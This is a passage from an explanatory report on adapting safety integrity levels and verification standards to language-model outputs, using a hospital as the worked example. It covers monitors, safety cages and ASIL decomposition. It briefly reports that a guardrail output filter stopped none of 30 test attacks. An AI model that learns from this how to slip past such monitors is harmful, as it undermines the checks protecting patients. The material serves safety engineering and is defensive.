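To apply these methods to text, we need to define exposure. For example, E4 could mean that the dangerous situation arises for more than one output in 10, E3 for more than one in 100, E2 for more than one in 1,000, and E1 for one in 1,000 or fewer.

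The hospital also has to decide whose reactions count toward controllability. It counts only people who would be involved even if nobody checked the leaflet, such as the nurse who gives the drug. It leaves out the editor who approves the leaflet, because the editor is there only to check it and the level determines how much checking leaflets need. If the hospital counted the editor, the check would lower the level, and the hospital might then count the same check again as a way of meeting that level.

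| Output class | Hazardous event | Automotive ratings | ASIL | Military control category | Criticality index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflet rewrites | A patient with internal bleeding stays at home | S3, E2, C3 | B | 4 | 3 |
| Consultation summaries | A doctor prescribes penicillin to an allergic patient | S3, E3, C2 | B | 4 | 3 |
| Replies to patients | A patient with chest pain waits for a routine appointment | S3, E2, C3 | B | 2 | 1 |
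| Dose suggestions | A doctor prescribes a dose based on a fabricated kidney result | S3, E3, C3 | C | 3 | 2 |
| Orders | A drug goes to the wrong patient, or an urgent drug comes too late | S3, E4, C2 | C | 2 | 1 |

Every class gets the top severity rating under both rules, because each contains an error that could kill somebody. Any difference between the classes' levels therefore comes from the other ratings.

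The fabricated kidney result sets the level for the dose row, even though a tenfold dose sounds worse, because the class has to take the higher of the two levels. A tenfold dose would endanger nearly every patient (E4), but a hospital that trusted its staff to notice could choose C1, which gives ASIL B. The fabricated kidney result endangers perhaps one patient in 20 (E3), but the dose looks normal (C3), which gives ASIL C.

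Both rules put orders at or near the top and leaflets and summaries lower. They differ on replies. Suppose one message in 200 describes an emergency. The automotive rule lowers the level because such messages are rare, which gives replies the same level as leaflets. The military rule for software has no exposure rating. A patient with chest pain must act at once on the reply, which fits category 2, so replies get the same level as orders. The FDA's method would also rate replies as high risk, since the patient may have no other evidence to go on.

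In this case the military rule seems closer to the truth, because of an assumption behind the automotive one. A faulty motor controller doesn't know whether somebody is crossing the road, so the fault and the dangerous situation coincide only by chance. With a language model, the situation is part of the input. An emergency message is unusual, and the model may be more likely to get it wrong for that reason. Suppose that it answers one routine message in 10,000 wrongly but one emergency in 50. Its average error rate is then about one in 5,000, and anyone who multiplied this by the share of emergencies would expect one dangerous reply in a million:

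1/5,000 × 1/200 = 1/1,000,000

The real figure is a hundred times higher:

1/50 × 1/200 = 1/10,000

A hospital that wants to use exposure ratings should therefore measure the error rate within the dangerous situation, not across all messages.

The military rule has its own problem with text, because it was written for software that controls equipment. Dose suggestions fit category 3 only if the doctor, the pharmacist and the nurse count as independent safeguards. If they don't, the hospital might choose category 4, since a suggestion on a screen harms nobody until a doctor acts on it. But category 4 has a more lenient index, so admitting that it had fewer safeguards would lower the requirement the hospital had to meet.

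### A scheme for language models

Otten and colleagues designed their LLM Risk Assessment Framework specifically for language models used in engineering companies. It has four levels of autonomy. At level 0, assisted, the model improves something a person has written. At level 1, guided, a person approves each of the model's suggestions. At level 2, supervised, the model completes tasks alone while a person monitors it. At level 3, fully automated, people use the model's output without further checks.

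The framework combines these with three levels of impact to give one of four risk levels. Low-impact mistakes do little harm or are reversible, medium-impact mistakes can spread into later work, and high-impact mistakes can seriously damage safety, reliability or legal compliance. At minimal risk, a company can use the model straight away under its normal quality procedures, with a person checking that the output is plausible. At high risk, the model needs extensive validation, a fallback and a structured assurance process.

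The requirements tool described earlier is low risk because it has autonomy level 1 and medium impact, while the legal tool is high risk because it has autonomy level 3 and high impact. Otten and colleagues suggest restoring human oversight to the legal tool, for example by having a legal expert verify the answer before anyone relies on it.

Otten and colleagues relate impact to severity and autonomy to controllability. The second comparison is inexact, because approving every output gives a person control only if that person can recognise a bad one. They account for this when they rate the legal tool, but for the requirements tool they assume that the engineer will notice deviations immediately.

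Otten and colleagues interpret exposure as how often and how widely people use the model, but they leave it out of the matrix, so a tool that five engineers open once a month gets the same risk level as one that 50,000 use every day. They also acknowledge that the framework still needs validation.

### Rare errors across millions of outputs

An error that very few users ever see can still be a regular event for the system's operator. Lohn illustrates this with an image classifier that handles ten images a second. It would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to meet even aviation's most lenient failure rate, one failure in 1,000 hours.

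The choice of what to count can also change the level. Besides its rule for software, MIL-STD-882E has an ordinary risk matrix for hazards whose probability someone can estimate. The guidance in the standard suggests numerical bands. A probability of at least one in 10 is "frequent", one between one in a million and one in 1,000 is "remote", and anything below one in a million is "improbable". Suppose that one output in two million contains an error that kills a patient, that each user requests 1,000 outputs a year, that a hospital has 2,000 users and that the supplier serves 500 hospitals:

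| What the analyst counts | Outputs | Expected fatal errors | Band | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One output | 1 | 0.0000005 | Improbable | Medium |
| One user for a year | 1,000 | 0.0005 | Remote | Serious |
| One hospital for a year | 2 million | 1 | Frequent | High |
| All the supplier's hospitals for a year | 1 billion | 500 | Frequent | High |

The same model with the same error rate can be a medium, serious or high risk, depending on how the analyst counts. The Department of Defense lets analysts choose whether to count per item, per flight hour, per missile firing or per year of service. It has separate descriptions for a single item and a whole fleet, and asks analysts to define the size of the fleet. Under the stricter ISO 26262, analysts must ignore the number of vehicles that carry the system.

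A good argument for the automotive approach is that a limit per patient or per output protects people equally wherever they go for treatment. Suppose instead that every organisation may have at most one fatal error in ten years. The hospital, with 2 million outputs a year, could then allow one fatal error in 20 million outputs, while a clinic with 1,000 outputs a year could allow one in 10,000. If the hospital were split into 2,000 such clinics, each could meet its limit while together they killed 200 patients a year.

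But the total matters to the supplier and to regulators. A supplier that expects 500 deaths a year can't dismiss them just because each output is safe enough. A bad update to one shared model could also introduce the same mistake in all 500 hospitals on the same day, whereas 500 separate models would be unlikely to fail at once.

Deciding how much to check each output is a somewhat different problem, for which it makes sense to count the harm that one output could do. Suppose 300 patients on blood thinners receive the same leaflet, and one in 200 of them will have internal bleeding. The exposure per reader is E2 and the level is ASIL B, as in the hospital's table. But the chance that at least one of the 300 readers will bleed is about 78 percent, so the exposure per leaflet is E4 and the level is ASIL D.

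The count per leaflet is the better guide to checking, because an editor who corrects one leaflet protects all 300 readers. A wrong leaflet reaches an average of 1.5 patients with internal bleeding, while a wrong reply reaches one patient, who has a one in 200 chance of being in an emergency. If the two classes had the same error rate in these situations, checking a leaflet would protect 300 times as many endangered patients as checking a reply.

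### Criticisms of risk matrices

Many people distrust tables that turn a few rough ratings into a level. The best-known criticism, Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), argues that such tables often give very different risks the same rating and can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. It also shows that they can do worse than random choice when severe accidents are rare and mild ones common, as is usually the case.

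The military matrix can rank a larger risk below a smaller one. One hazard might have a 9 in 10,000 chance of causing a $9 million loss, and another a 2 in a million chance of causing a $10 million loss. Both probabilities count as remote. The $9 million loss is critical, so the matrix gives a medium risk, while the $10 million loss is catastrophic and gives a serious risk. Yet the expected loss is $8,100 from the medium risk and $20 from the serious one, a factor of 405. The matrix gets the order wrong mainly because the remote band covers a thousandfold range of probabilities.

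Narrower bands would help. If each step on the automotive scales stood for a factor of ten, adding the ratings would roughly multiply the underlying quantities, so the total would roughly track the risk. Even then, a hazard near the top of all three of its bands could be almost 100 times as risky as one a level higher but at the bottom of its bands.

A more practical defence is that engineers use integrity levels to decide how much work to do, which may not require a fine ranking. The Department of Defense says explicitly that its software matrix doesn't measure risk, and it generally prefers representative numerical data where they exist. This defence answers only part of the objection, since Cox also complains that matrices misdirect effort. The usual excuse for rough ratings, that nobody can quantify software failures, is weaker for language models because researchers can count their errors.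 But the studies of medical notes showed that those counts can change severalfold with the prompt or the person grading.

Raters also disagree. In the study by Wu and colleagues, two functional safety engineers independently reviewed each case and agreed about 90 percent of the time before a senior engineer settled the differences. That agreement is high, but the engineers had trained on the same definitions and edge cases and were reviewing analyses that other experts had already completed. If the 90 percent applied separately to severity, exposure and controllability, and the disagreements were independent, the engineers would agree on all three in only about 73 percent of cases. A hospital team rating text for the first time would probably agree less often.

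Some differences in grade come from policy. AEDC, a US Air Force test complex, uses its own version of the military software matrix, which classifies every "serious" risk as high. Its engineers could therefore report a different grade from colleagues elsewhere even if they agreed on every fact about a system.

People can also choose ratings to get the level they want. Moving from C3 to C2 lowers the automotive level by one, and a hospital short of pharmacists has an obvious reason to decide that nurses "normally" catch a mistake. The hospital can limit this by writing down the reason for each rating and having somebody outside the project review it. It could also try each doubtful rating one step higher and see whether the level changes.

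### Can language models assign the ratings?

Wu and colleagues tested whether models could do this work for carmakers. They collected 3,000 hazard analyses from industrial projects, all about a car producing drive force when it shouldn't. Nine models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, analysed 1,000 of these cases after seeing three similar examples with the experts' answers.

The models identified who was in danger well but were much worse at explaining how the situation led to the hazardous event, where the best score was about 0.2 out of 1. In one case, a car was going downhill with another vehicle 33 metres ahead, but the model described a straight road and left out the distance. Details like these affect whether a driver can avoid the collision.

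The ratings were poor as well. Wu and colleagues scored them with a measure that gives rare levels the same weight as common ones, where 1 is perfect:

| Rating | Best model score | Score of a few simple rules |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.514 | 0.444 |
| Exposure | 0.318 | 0.113 |
| Controllability | 0.216 | 0.145 |
| ASIL | 0.261 | 0.171 |

The simple rules used only basic facts such as the type of road, the weather and the difference in speed. They beat 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt on controllability. In the junction example, where the driver had room to react, a model rated controllability as C3 instead of C1, which raised the level from ASIL B to ASIL D.

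That mistake would waste effort but harm nobody. Rating a hazard as QM when it needs an ASIL is more dangerous. The models did this in 14.9 percent of the cases that experts had rated A, B or C. When Wu and colleagues asked them to write out their reasoning first, the figure rose to 41.0 percent. Among ASIL C cases, the highest level in the collection, it rose from 10.8 to 39.2 percent. The best overall accuracy, 53 percent, also came from a model that wrote out its reasoning, perhaps because QM was so common in the data that choosing it was often correct.

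Newer models may do better, and three examples may be too few to convey how a particular group of engineers interprets "normally controllable". The study also covers only one kind of car fault. Still, if a hospital lets a model propose ratings for its output classes, a person should review every QM rating with particular care. A class wrongly rated QM drops out of the procedure and might not be reviewed again until a patient is harmed.

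## What checks each level would require

Rating dose suggestions ASIL C protects patients only if the hospital knows what ASIL C requires beyond ASIL B. Standards for ordinary software list the tasks required at each level, with more tasks at higher levels, and set rules for who may carry them out.

### Levels as lists of tasks

For each level of aircraft software, DO-178C sets a number of objectives, such as showing that the finished program meets its requirements. Developers must meet some of these "with independence", which according to Ansys' *What is DO-178C?* means that someone other than the person who produced an item has to verify it. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* gives the same totals as Ansys but different counts for independence:

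| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With independence (Ansys) | With independence (Rapita Systems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | 33 |
| B | Several injuries or deaths | 69 | 18 | 21 |
| C | Discomfort or minor injury | 62 | 5 | 8 |
| D | Minor inconvenience | 26 | 2 | 5 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two companies' counts differ by three at every level from D to A, probably because Rapita Systems includes the three objectives for dealing with the certification authority, which are the same at all four levels. This difference doesn't affect how much the counts rise from one level to the next. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the US aviation regulator, lists 13 objectives that need independence at Level B but not at Level C, and both companies' counts rise by 13 between those levels.

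The biggest increase in work is from Level D to Level C, which adds 36 objectives. At Level D, developers mainly show that the program meets its high-level requirements. At Level C, they must also write detailed requirements for its parts, show that the code follows them, and run tests that execute every statement. Level B adds tests that take every decision in the code both ways. Level A adds tests showing that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

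Above Level C, the main change is who does the checking. Levels B and A together add only nine objectives, but they raise the number that require independence by 25. A hospital could similarly have the doctor who asked for a dose suggestion check it at one level, and have a pharmacist make the same check at the next.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has a comparable standard, IEEE 1012, for software in any industry. IEEE (2005) defines four integrity levels, with 4 the strictest, and a minimum set of tasks for each. The tasks include analyses, reviews, inspections and tests, and a project can add optional ones. All of this work runs alongside development, so reviewers can find a bad requirement before anyone writes code for it. The current edition, IEEE (2025), keeps the four levels and also covers hardware and whole systems.

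IEEE defines independence more strictly than DO-178C does, requiring a fully independent checking organisation to be separate from the developers technically, managerially and financially. For the hospital, this would mean that the pharmacists who review orders didn't help set up the assistant, don't report to the manager in charge of it, and don't depend on that manager for their budget. A pharmacist who meets only the first condition might still feel pressure to approve orders quickly.

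### Tools that write code and documents

Engineers have long used programs that write or check other programs. A compiler, for example, turns source code into instructions that a processor can run. The compiler is not installed in the car, but a fault in it can introduce an error into the car's software. Rules for such tools are the closest precedent for language models that draft code, test reports or other engineering documents.

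Under part 8 of ISO 26262, a carmaker rates each tool in two ways. Tool impact is TI2 if a malfunction could introduce an error into a safety-related part or fail to detect one, and TI1 if it couldn't. Tool error detection is TD1 if the carmaker has high confidence that its process would prevent or catch a wrong output, TD2 if it has medium confidence, and TD3 otherwise. The two ratings give a tool confidence level (TCL):

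| | TD1: high confidence | TD2: medium confidence | TD3: low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1: no possible impact | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2: possible impact | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

At TCL1 the carmaker can use the tool without further evidence. At TCL2 or TCL3 it has to qualify the tool by showing that it is dependable enough for the job. The carmaker can show a record of successful use, assess how the supplier developed the tool, test the tool itself, or show that the supplier followed a safety standard. The last two methods are preferred at ASIL D.

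In aviation, developers similarly need to qualify a tool only if it replaces or reduces some of the work under DO-178C and nobody verifies its output. The companion standard, DO-330, has five qualification levels, and the strictest applies to a tool that writes Level A code without any later verification.

Suppose a language model writes a small function for automatic parking that should let the car steer itself only at 10 km/h or less. The speed sensor gives readings in metres per second, but the model writes the comparison as if they were in kilometres per hour. The car can therefore steer itself at up to 10 metres per second, which is 36 km/h.

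The engineer asks the same model to write the tests. One test uses a speed of 5, which the function allows, and another uses 15, which it refuses. Both tests pass, and together they execute every statement and take the decision both ways. For a decision this simple, that meets even the coverage rule for Level A, because coverage measures how much of the code the tests exercise, not whether their expected answers are right.

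If these tests are the only check, the carmaker has little reason to think they would catch the model's errors, so the ratings are TD3 and TCL3. Suppose a second engineer, who hasn't seen the code, writes tests from the requirement and tries the function in a simulated car travelling at 20 km/h. The sensor reports 5.6, the function allows the car to steer itself, and the test fails. With a thorough set of such tests and an independent code review, the carmaker could argue for TD1 and therefore TCL1, because the model's errors would be much less likely to reach a car, even though the model is no more reliable than before.

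The same ratings work for documents. A model-written test report that wrongly records a pass puts no new error into the car, but it can stop people from finding one already there, so the model still gets TI2. Someone has to compare the report with the raw results, because it can't be tested by running it.

A low tool confidence level saves the carmaker the work of qualifying the language model, but the parking function keeps its ASIL, and the carmaker still has to do all the verification of the code for that level. Qualifying the model would be difficult because a record of successful use is weak evidence if the supplier keeps updating the model, and the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to have followed a safety standard. Standards bodies are still working on rules for this. A June 2026 presentation from ELISA, a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems, lists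 a draft standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

### A ladder of checks for text

None of these standards lists tasks for dose suggestions or leaflets. But organisations can define levels of their own, and ISO/IEC/IEEE (2023) publish a standard, 15026-3, to help professional bodies and government agencies do so. It prescribes no particular set of levels. A professional body for pharmacists could therefore write a scheme for AI-written text that began with the checks available, roughly from weakest to strongest:

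| External check | Example in the hospital | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Format rule | A dose must have a number, a unit and a drug on the hospital's list | A tenfold dose in the right format |
| Comparison with a source | A program compares the allergies in a summary with the pharmacy's record | An error that is also in the record |
| Execution or recalculation | A program recalculates a dose from the laboratory's own kidney result | The right dose of the wrong drug |
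| Independent expert review | A pharmacist works out a dose before seeing the suggestion | A mistake that the pharmacist makes too |
| Formal proof | A mathematical proof that the ordering software never releases an order before the dose check has finished | A hazard that nobody included in the proof |

The order is only approximate. A program that recalculates the dose will always catch an arithmetic error that a tired pharmacist may miss, but it won't detect that the patient should stop taking the drug. A class with a higher level therefore usually needs its own check as well as the one for the level below.

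For the five hospital classes, a reasonable set of minimums would be:

| Output class | Level from the earlier analysis | Minimum checks |
|---|---|---|
| Leaflet rewrites | ASIL B per reader, D per leaflet | Comparison of every warning with the approved original; review by a clinician other than the editor |
| Consultation summaries | ASIL B | Comparison with the recording in both directions; comparison of drugs and allergies with the record; the doctor's signature |
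| Replies to patients | ASIL B, military index 1 | Search of each incoming message for emergency symptoms; comparison of the recipient with the record; a clinician's approval of any medical advice |
| Dose suggestions | ASIL C | Recalculation from the laboratory's and pharmacy's own data; pharmacist review for high-risk drugs |
| Orders | ASIL C, military index 1 | The same recalculation; comparison of the patient's identity; pharmacist review; formal proof of the rule for releasing orders |

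Leaflets get an expert review partly because it takes so little time per patient. If a clinician spends half an hour on a leaflet for 300 readers, the review takes six seconds per reader. But if the hospital produced 1,000 summaries a day and a second clinician spent five minutes on each, the reviews would take about 83 hours a day, so it makes more sense for programs to do most of that checking and show the signing doctor what they find.

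Recalculating a dose matters more than having a second person review it. A program that fetches the kidney result from the laboratory would expose a fabricated result, but a pharmacist who sees only the dose would probably miss it.

The patient's message needs a check as well as the drafted reply. Somebody with chest pain shouldn't have to wait for a clinician to approve a draft. If a program finds an emergency symptom in the message, it can alert the staff and immediately tell the patient to call an ambulance. The program will miss unusual descriptions, so the clinician still has to read the message along with the draft.

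More checking can also do harm. Redmill points out in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* that people often forget the hazards of the safety system itself, such as a fire system that releases a smothering agent into a crowded room when there is no fire. In the hospital, the equivalent hazard is delaying an urgent antibiotic order until a pharmacist reviews it. Urgent orders should therefore go out after the automatic checks alone, and a pharmacist should review them within minutes.

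Formal proof is realistic for only a small part of what needs checking. Engineers have methods for proving precise statements about ordinary software, such as "no order is sent before its dose check has passed", but nobody can prove that a reply is good medical advice.

### Where a check gets its answers

The ladder sorts checks by method. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, a paper from August, instead sorts them by the source of the right answer and by what a pass guarantees. The result is six Verification Autonomy Levels:

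| Level | Source of the right answer | What a pass guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | A language model's own judgement | Nothing |
| L1 | Fixed rules taken from the task | The output fits the rules |
| L2 | An independent answer known to be correct, or a measurement | What the output contains is correct |
| L3 | A property that a program can decide completely | Nothing is missing, for that one property |
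| L4 | A proof system for a whole class of properties | Nothing is missing, within that class |
| L5 | A universal method | Nothing is missing, for any property; Yin argues that this is impossible |

The main division is between checking that an answer is correct and checking that it is complete. In one of Yin's experiments, a model gave the answer 2 to a mathematics problem whose full answer was 0 and 2. A program put 2 back into the problem, found that it worked and passed the answer. It missed the 0 because it tested only the answer the model had given. A second program solved the equation itself, compared the two sets of answers and found the omission. Testing more of a model's proposed answers doesn't help with this kind of error.

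Checks on medical summaries have the same weakness. A program that looks up each sentence of a summary in the recording tests correctness but can't find omissions. To find those, it also has to look for each important fact from the recording in the summary, so the hospital's minimum for summaries includes both checks. No program can fully decide which facts are important, however. For questions about the open world, such as whether a diagnosis is right, Yin considers L2 the highest level possible.

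The hospital can sometimes get around this by replacing part of a difficult judgement with a simple text search. If its leaflets on blood thinners must contain 12 warnings in fixed wording, a program can establish that all 12 are there, which would be an L3 check. Fixed wording makes the leaflet a little less readable, and the list of warnings could still be incomplete.

Yin does something similar with appendicitis, using an established scoring rule with eight inputs. When a model made a confident diagnosis without laboratory results, the program calculated that the score could be anywhere from 3 to 8, rather than guessing the missing values, and did not support the diagnosis. In the same set of fictional cases, a simpler rule about missing information flagged three overconfident diagnoses, one of which a human reviewer had marked as correct.

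Some grades are stricter than the ladder suggests. Yin puts recalculation at L1 when it shows only that a calculation is repeatable, because a wrong weight would give the same wrong dose both times. A check by a second language model gets L0, even if the model comes from another company, because it may make the same kinds of mistake as the first.

Yin's scheme has had little testing. It has one author, and the case studies are small and use a single family of models. In the mathematics study, a system with the full set of checks solved 16, 15 and 13 of 20 problems over three runs, while the model alone solved all 20 each time. Yin suggests that the checks help by reporting errors rather than by improving accuracy, but acknowledges not having measured that benefit.

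It is also unclear whether people would assign the same levels. Yin had language models grade about 50 checking methods and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models agreed fairly well with each other, at 0.77 to 0.84, but less well with Yin, at 0.43 to 0.55. No independent human raters have graded the methods. The distinction between correctness and completeness is much older than language models, so it doesn't depend on these results, but it is too early for a hospital to write the six levels into a contract.

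### Matching the checks to the consequences

Yin's levels describe what kind of evidence a check provides, whereas DO-178C levels describe how bad a failure would be. They are easy to confuse because both use a short scale where higher grades sound safer, but they can vary independently. For example, a program might completely verify the sorting of a canteen menu (L3), although a wrong order would harm nobody. A wrong reply to a patient with chest pain could be fatal, but the best available check on such a reply is L2.

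The deployer has to connect the two scales. Yin suggests doing so by asking how much harm an unnoticed error would do and whether a program could decide the question completely. If the harm would be small, L1 or L2 is enough unless L3 costs very little. If the harm would be serious and a program can decide the question, L3 or L4 should be mandatory. If the harm would be serious and no program can decide it, the deployer should use an L2 check, add human review and tell users about the remaining risk. The hospital's replies and most of its summaries belong in the last group.

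Matching a check's grade to the possible harm, even when done well, does not show how often the check works. Yin tested NeMo Guardrails, a set of filters from the chipmaker Nvidia that use a language model to screen another model's inputs and outputs. The input and output filters are both graded L0, but in 30 runs of each of two kinds of attack, the input filter stopped every attack and the output filter stopped none. A hospital therefore needs to know a check's detection coverage as well as its grade.

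### Does more rigour mean fewer failures?

All of this assumes that stricter requirements lead to fewer dangerous failures, which is still disputed after decades of use in ordinary software. IEEE warns that following its standard doesn't automatically prevent loss of life. Redmill says that the processes for each SIL come from value judgements about what would support a reasonable claim, and that following them doesn't necessarily achieve the SIL. He also cites Lindsay and McDermid, who complained in 1997 that the standards gave little guidance on assessing whether a system had reached its level. *Software SILs*, in the SCSC Newsletter, finds no technical basis for linking the recommended techniques to the failure rate that a SIL implies.

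Holloway and Graydon report that the committee that wrote DO-178C broadly agreed that nearly all its objectives were necessary, but did not agree on the reasons. They report even less agreement on why an objective belonged at one level and not another.

Thomas (2003), in *Issues in Safety Assurance*, argues that SILs harm safety and that the industry should abandon them. The main evidence is a 2001 study by German and Mooney, who used automated analysis to look for defects in aircraft software that had already been developed to Level A or B. They found no significant difference between the two levels. The programming language seemed to matter more. Code in C had one defect in every 6 to 60 lines, while code in SPARK, a language designed for rigorous analysis, had one in every 250. About 1 percent of the defects had safety implications.

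This is weaker evidence against graded rigour than it appears, because Levels A and B require nearly the same work. In the current edition, 69 of the 71 objectives for Level A also apply at Level B, and the earlier edition that governed this code was similar. Comparing Levels A and D would be a much better test. But the finding counts against the extra independence required at Level A, which is the main difference between Levels A and B.

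A good safety record doesn't by itself show that equipment meets its SIL, because a SIL limits dangerous failures, most of which don't end in an accident. *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?* (Short, 2019) estimated that SIL 4 railway signalling equipment had run for about 710 million hours without causing an accident. Counting one accident to be cautious gives a rate of about 1.4 per billion hours. In Britain, trains passed red signals in potentially dangerous circumstances about 500 times for each resulting accident. From this, Short inferred a dangerous failure rate of between one per 10 million hours and one per million hours, which is the range for SIL 2.

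The equipment may have performed better than SIL 2, because Short had data for only a small part of the equipment in service. With plausible guesses for some of the rest, the estimate reached the edge of the SIL 4 range. But Short had no figures for equipment with lower SILs, so the study can't show that SIL 4 equipment fails less often.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) say in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to verify software against its specification. The failures have come from the safety requirements. Before the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for instance, the hazard of a single faulty sensor had not been properly addressed. They also argue that critical systems need different development methods, not just more effort with everyday ones.

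Their evidence suggests that aviation practice works as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the differences between levels contribute. It also gives the hospital a reason to spend time on its hazard table, because a pharmacist who checks every dose perfectly can still miss a hazard that nobody has told them to look for.

Thomas's objection suggests a useful change to the method. Thomas argues that the techniques that actually reduce defects also save money, so developers should use them at every level. Format rules, comparisons and recalculations cost very little per output once built. The hospital could run them on every class where they apply and use the grading only to allocate expert time, which it can't supply for everything.

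The hospital can also get better evidence than these software engineers had by inserting known errors into a sample of its outputs and counting how many the recalculation program catches and how many the pharmacist catches. If the pharmacist finds almost nothing that the program missed, the hospital should move the pharmacist's checking hours to replies or leaflets, regardless of the level assigned to the doses.

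## Letting the check, not the model, carry the safety requirement

The gas vessel's ordinary control system needs no integrity level, because the vessel's safety depends on the shut-off and the relief valve. A hospital could treat a language model the same way, with the model proposing a dose and a much simpler program permitting, limiting or replacing it. The hospital would then have to show that the simple program works, which is a familiar engineering task, instead of showing that the model does.

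Bloomfield and Rushby call this the dependability perspective. In the alternative, the trustworthiness perspective, engineers try to build enough confidence in the AI itself. Bloomfield and Rushby expect real systems to fall somewhere between the two. For instance, a complicated check that uses some AI might be backed by simpler checks, the last of which is conventional software that engineers can verify fully.

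The idea of letting a check carry the safety requirement is older than language models. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) points to Simplex, a design in which an advanced controller runs the equipment only while a trusted module can keep it safe, and a verified backup takes over otherwise. A later version, Black-Box Simplex, works with controllers whose internal workings can't be inspected, which is closer to the case of language models.

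### Three ways to build a check around a model

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), describes three arrangements that designers can use alone or together.

In the simplest design, a monitor watches the AI system and switches to a backup when it detects something unsafe. The backup doesn't use AI and can be as crude as turning the power off. In the hospital, the monitor could recalculate each dose from the laboratory's data. If its result differed from the AI's suggestion, the backup would show the doctor the standard dosing table instead.

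A monitor can examine inputs as well as outputs. For example, it might reject a child's record if the hospital has tested the assistant only on adults. But according to the technical report, simple limits on inputs are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data, especially when the inputs have many dimensions. A program can easily screen out patients under 18, but not every unusual combination of illnesses. Checking the output is more useful here because it can catch an error whatever its cause.

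The switch also has to happen in time to prevent harm. A car can't stop instantly, so its monitor must act while a safe stop is still possible. Text is easier, because a dose suggestion can't harm anyone until somebody reads it, and a program can hold it back while the check runs.

Another arrangement is a supervisor, sometimes called a safety cage, that keeps the AI system's actions within safe limits. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) describes one for insulin dosing. The model proposes doses but has no direct access to the pump. If a dose would raise the active insulin in the patient's body above a safe limit, a fixed program reduces the dose to stay within that limit. If the patient's blood sugar is nearly too low and falling fast, the program cancels everything except the background insulin.

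The paper overstates the pump's safety when it describes it as "impervious to isolated LLM hallucinations". Neither rule would catch a model that wrongly proposed no insulin for a patient with dangerously high blood sugar. The limits could be tighter, but the technical report notes that simple limits can restrict an AI system so much that it merely imitates the limiter. For example, a cage that allowed only the standard dose would be very safe, but it would make the model unnecessary.

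The remaining arrangement is redundancy, where several AI systems do the same job and a program combines their answers or takes a vote. Using different teams, training data and hardware makes the systems less likely to all fail together, but it is hard to establish how much less likely for language models. Of the arrangements, redundancy does the least to avoid the need to certify AI, because every answer still comes from an AI system.

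### Moving the integrity level to the check

Carmakers divide a safety requirement between parts using a formal rule called ASIL decomposition. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011) describes it as replacing one requirement with redundant ones so that engineers can adjust the ASIL of each. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (Mohan, 2018) lists permitted divisions. ASIL D can become C and A, or B and B, ASIL C can become B and A, and any level can become itself plus QM (ordinary quality management). If QM counts as 0 and A to D count as 1 to 4, the levels of the parts add up to the original level.

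When a safety requirement is divided between parts, the parts must be sufficiently independent, and each must satisfy the original requirement (*Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, 2025). If they aren't independent enough, each keeps the original ASIL (*ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems*, 2019), so dividing the requirement gains nothing.

The hospital's dose suggestions are rated ASIL C. Dividing ASIL C into B and A would leave the model with at least ASIL A, and the hospital would have to show that its supplier had developed the model to that level. Dividing it into C and QM is more practical, because the full ASIL C requirement then applies only to the check, which is a small program that a reviewer can read.

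Both conditions affect how the hospital builds that program. The program must get the kidney result from the laboratory, not from the model's summary, or one fabricated number could make both the model and the program fail. The model must not be able to place an order without going through the program. And the program must be able to prevent the overdose by itself, so a rule that blocks only extreme doses isn't enough.

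Higher SILs usually call for more separation between the component that does the work and the one that checks it. *SafeDSE* (2026), a method for designing safety-related computer systems, includes a catalogue of these "doer/checker" designs. The catalogue assigns a basic pair to SIL 1 or 2, a pair with an isolated checker to SIL 3, and a design with two checkers to SIL 3 or 4. It covers conventional programs, so these exact levels may not apply to a language model and its check.

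Researchers have begun to consider decomposition for transformers, the neural networks behind most language models. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) cites earlier work in which a vehicle checks, while running, that its redundant parts are independent, then sets up suitable monitoring and voting.

Blocking an output also has to be safe. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) notes that the automotive standard tacitly assumes a faulty function can be made safe by switching it off, which isn't true of a driverless car's steering. A doctor who gets no dose suggestion can look up the dose, but a patient with chest pain who gets no reply may come to harm. This is another reason to send such patients the automatic advice to call an ambulance.

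### How much the check has to catch

The arithmetic for one check is:

residual error rate = model error rate × (1 − detection coverage)

Suppose that 2 dose suggestions in 100 are harmfully wrong and the hospital will tolerate 1 in 10,000. Then:

1/10,000 = 2/100 × (1 − coverage)

1 − coverage = 0.0001 / 0.02 = 0.005

The check needs a coverage of 99.5 percent, which means that it may miss only one harmful dose in 200.

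This calculation still relies partly on the model. If an update doubled the model's error rate to 4 in 100, the same check would let through 2 harmful doses in 10,000. To avoid relying on the model at all, the hospital would have to assume that every suggestion could be wrong, and the check would then need 99.99 percent coverage.

The formula also assumes that the check blocks what it catches. Many systems try to correct the error instead, and Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, extend the formula to cover this. Their program extracts facts such as molecular formulas from a model's answer and compares them with databases. When a fact is wrong, the program gives the model the right value and asks it to try again. The error rate afterwards is:

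new error rate = old error rate × (1 − detection × repair) + (1 − old error rate) × false alarms × damage

Here "repair" is the share of detected errors that the system fixes, and "damage" is the share of falsely flagged answers that it changes from right to wrong. For molecular formulas, the old error rate was 22 percent, detection was 82 percent and repair was 97 percent. Leaving out the false alarms gives:

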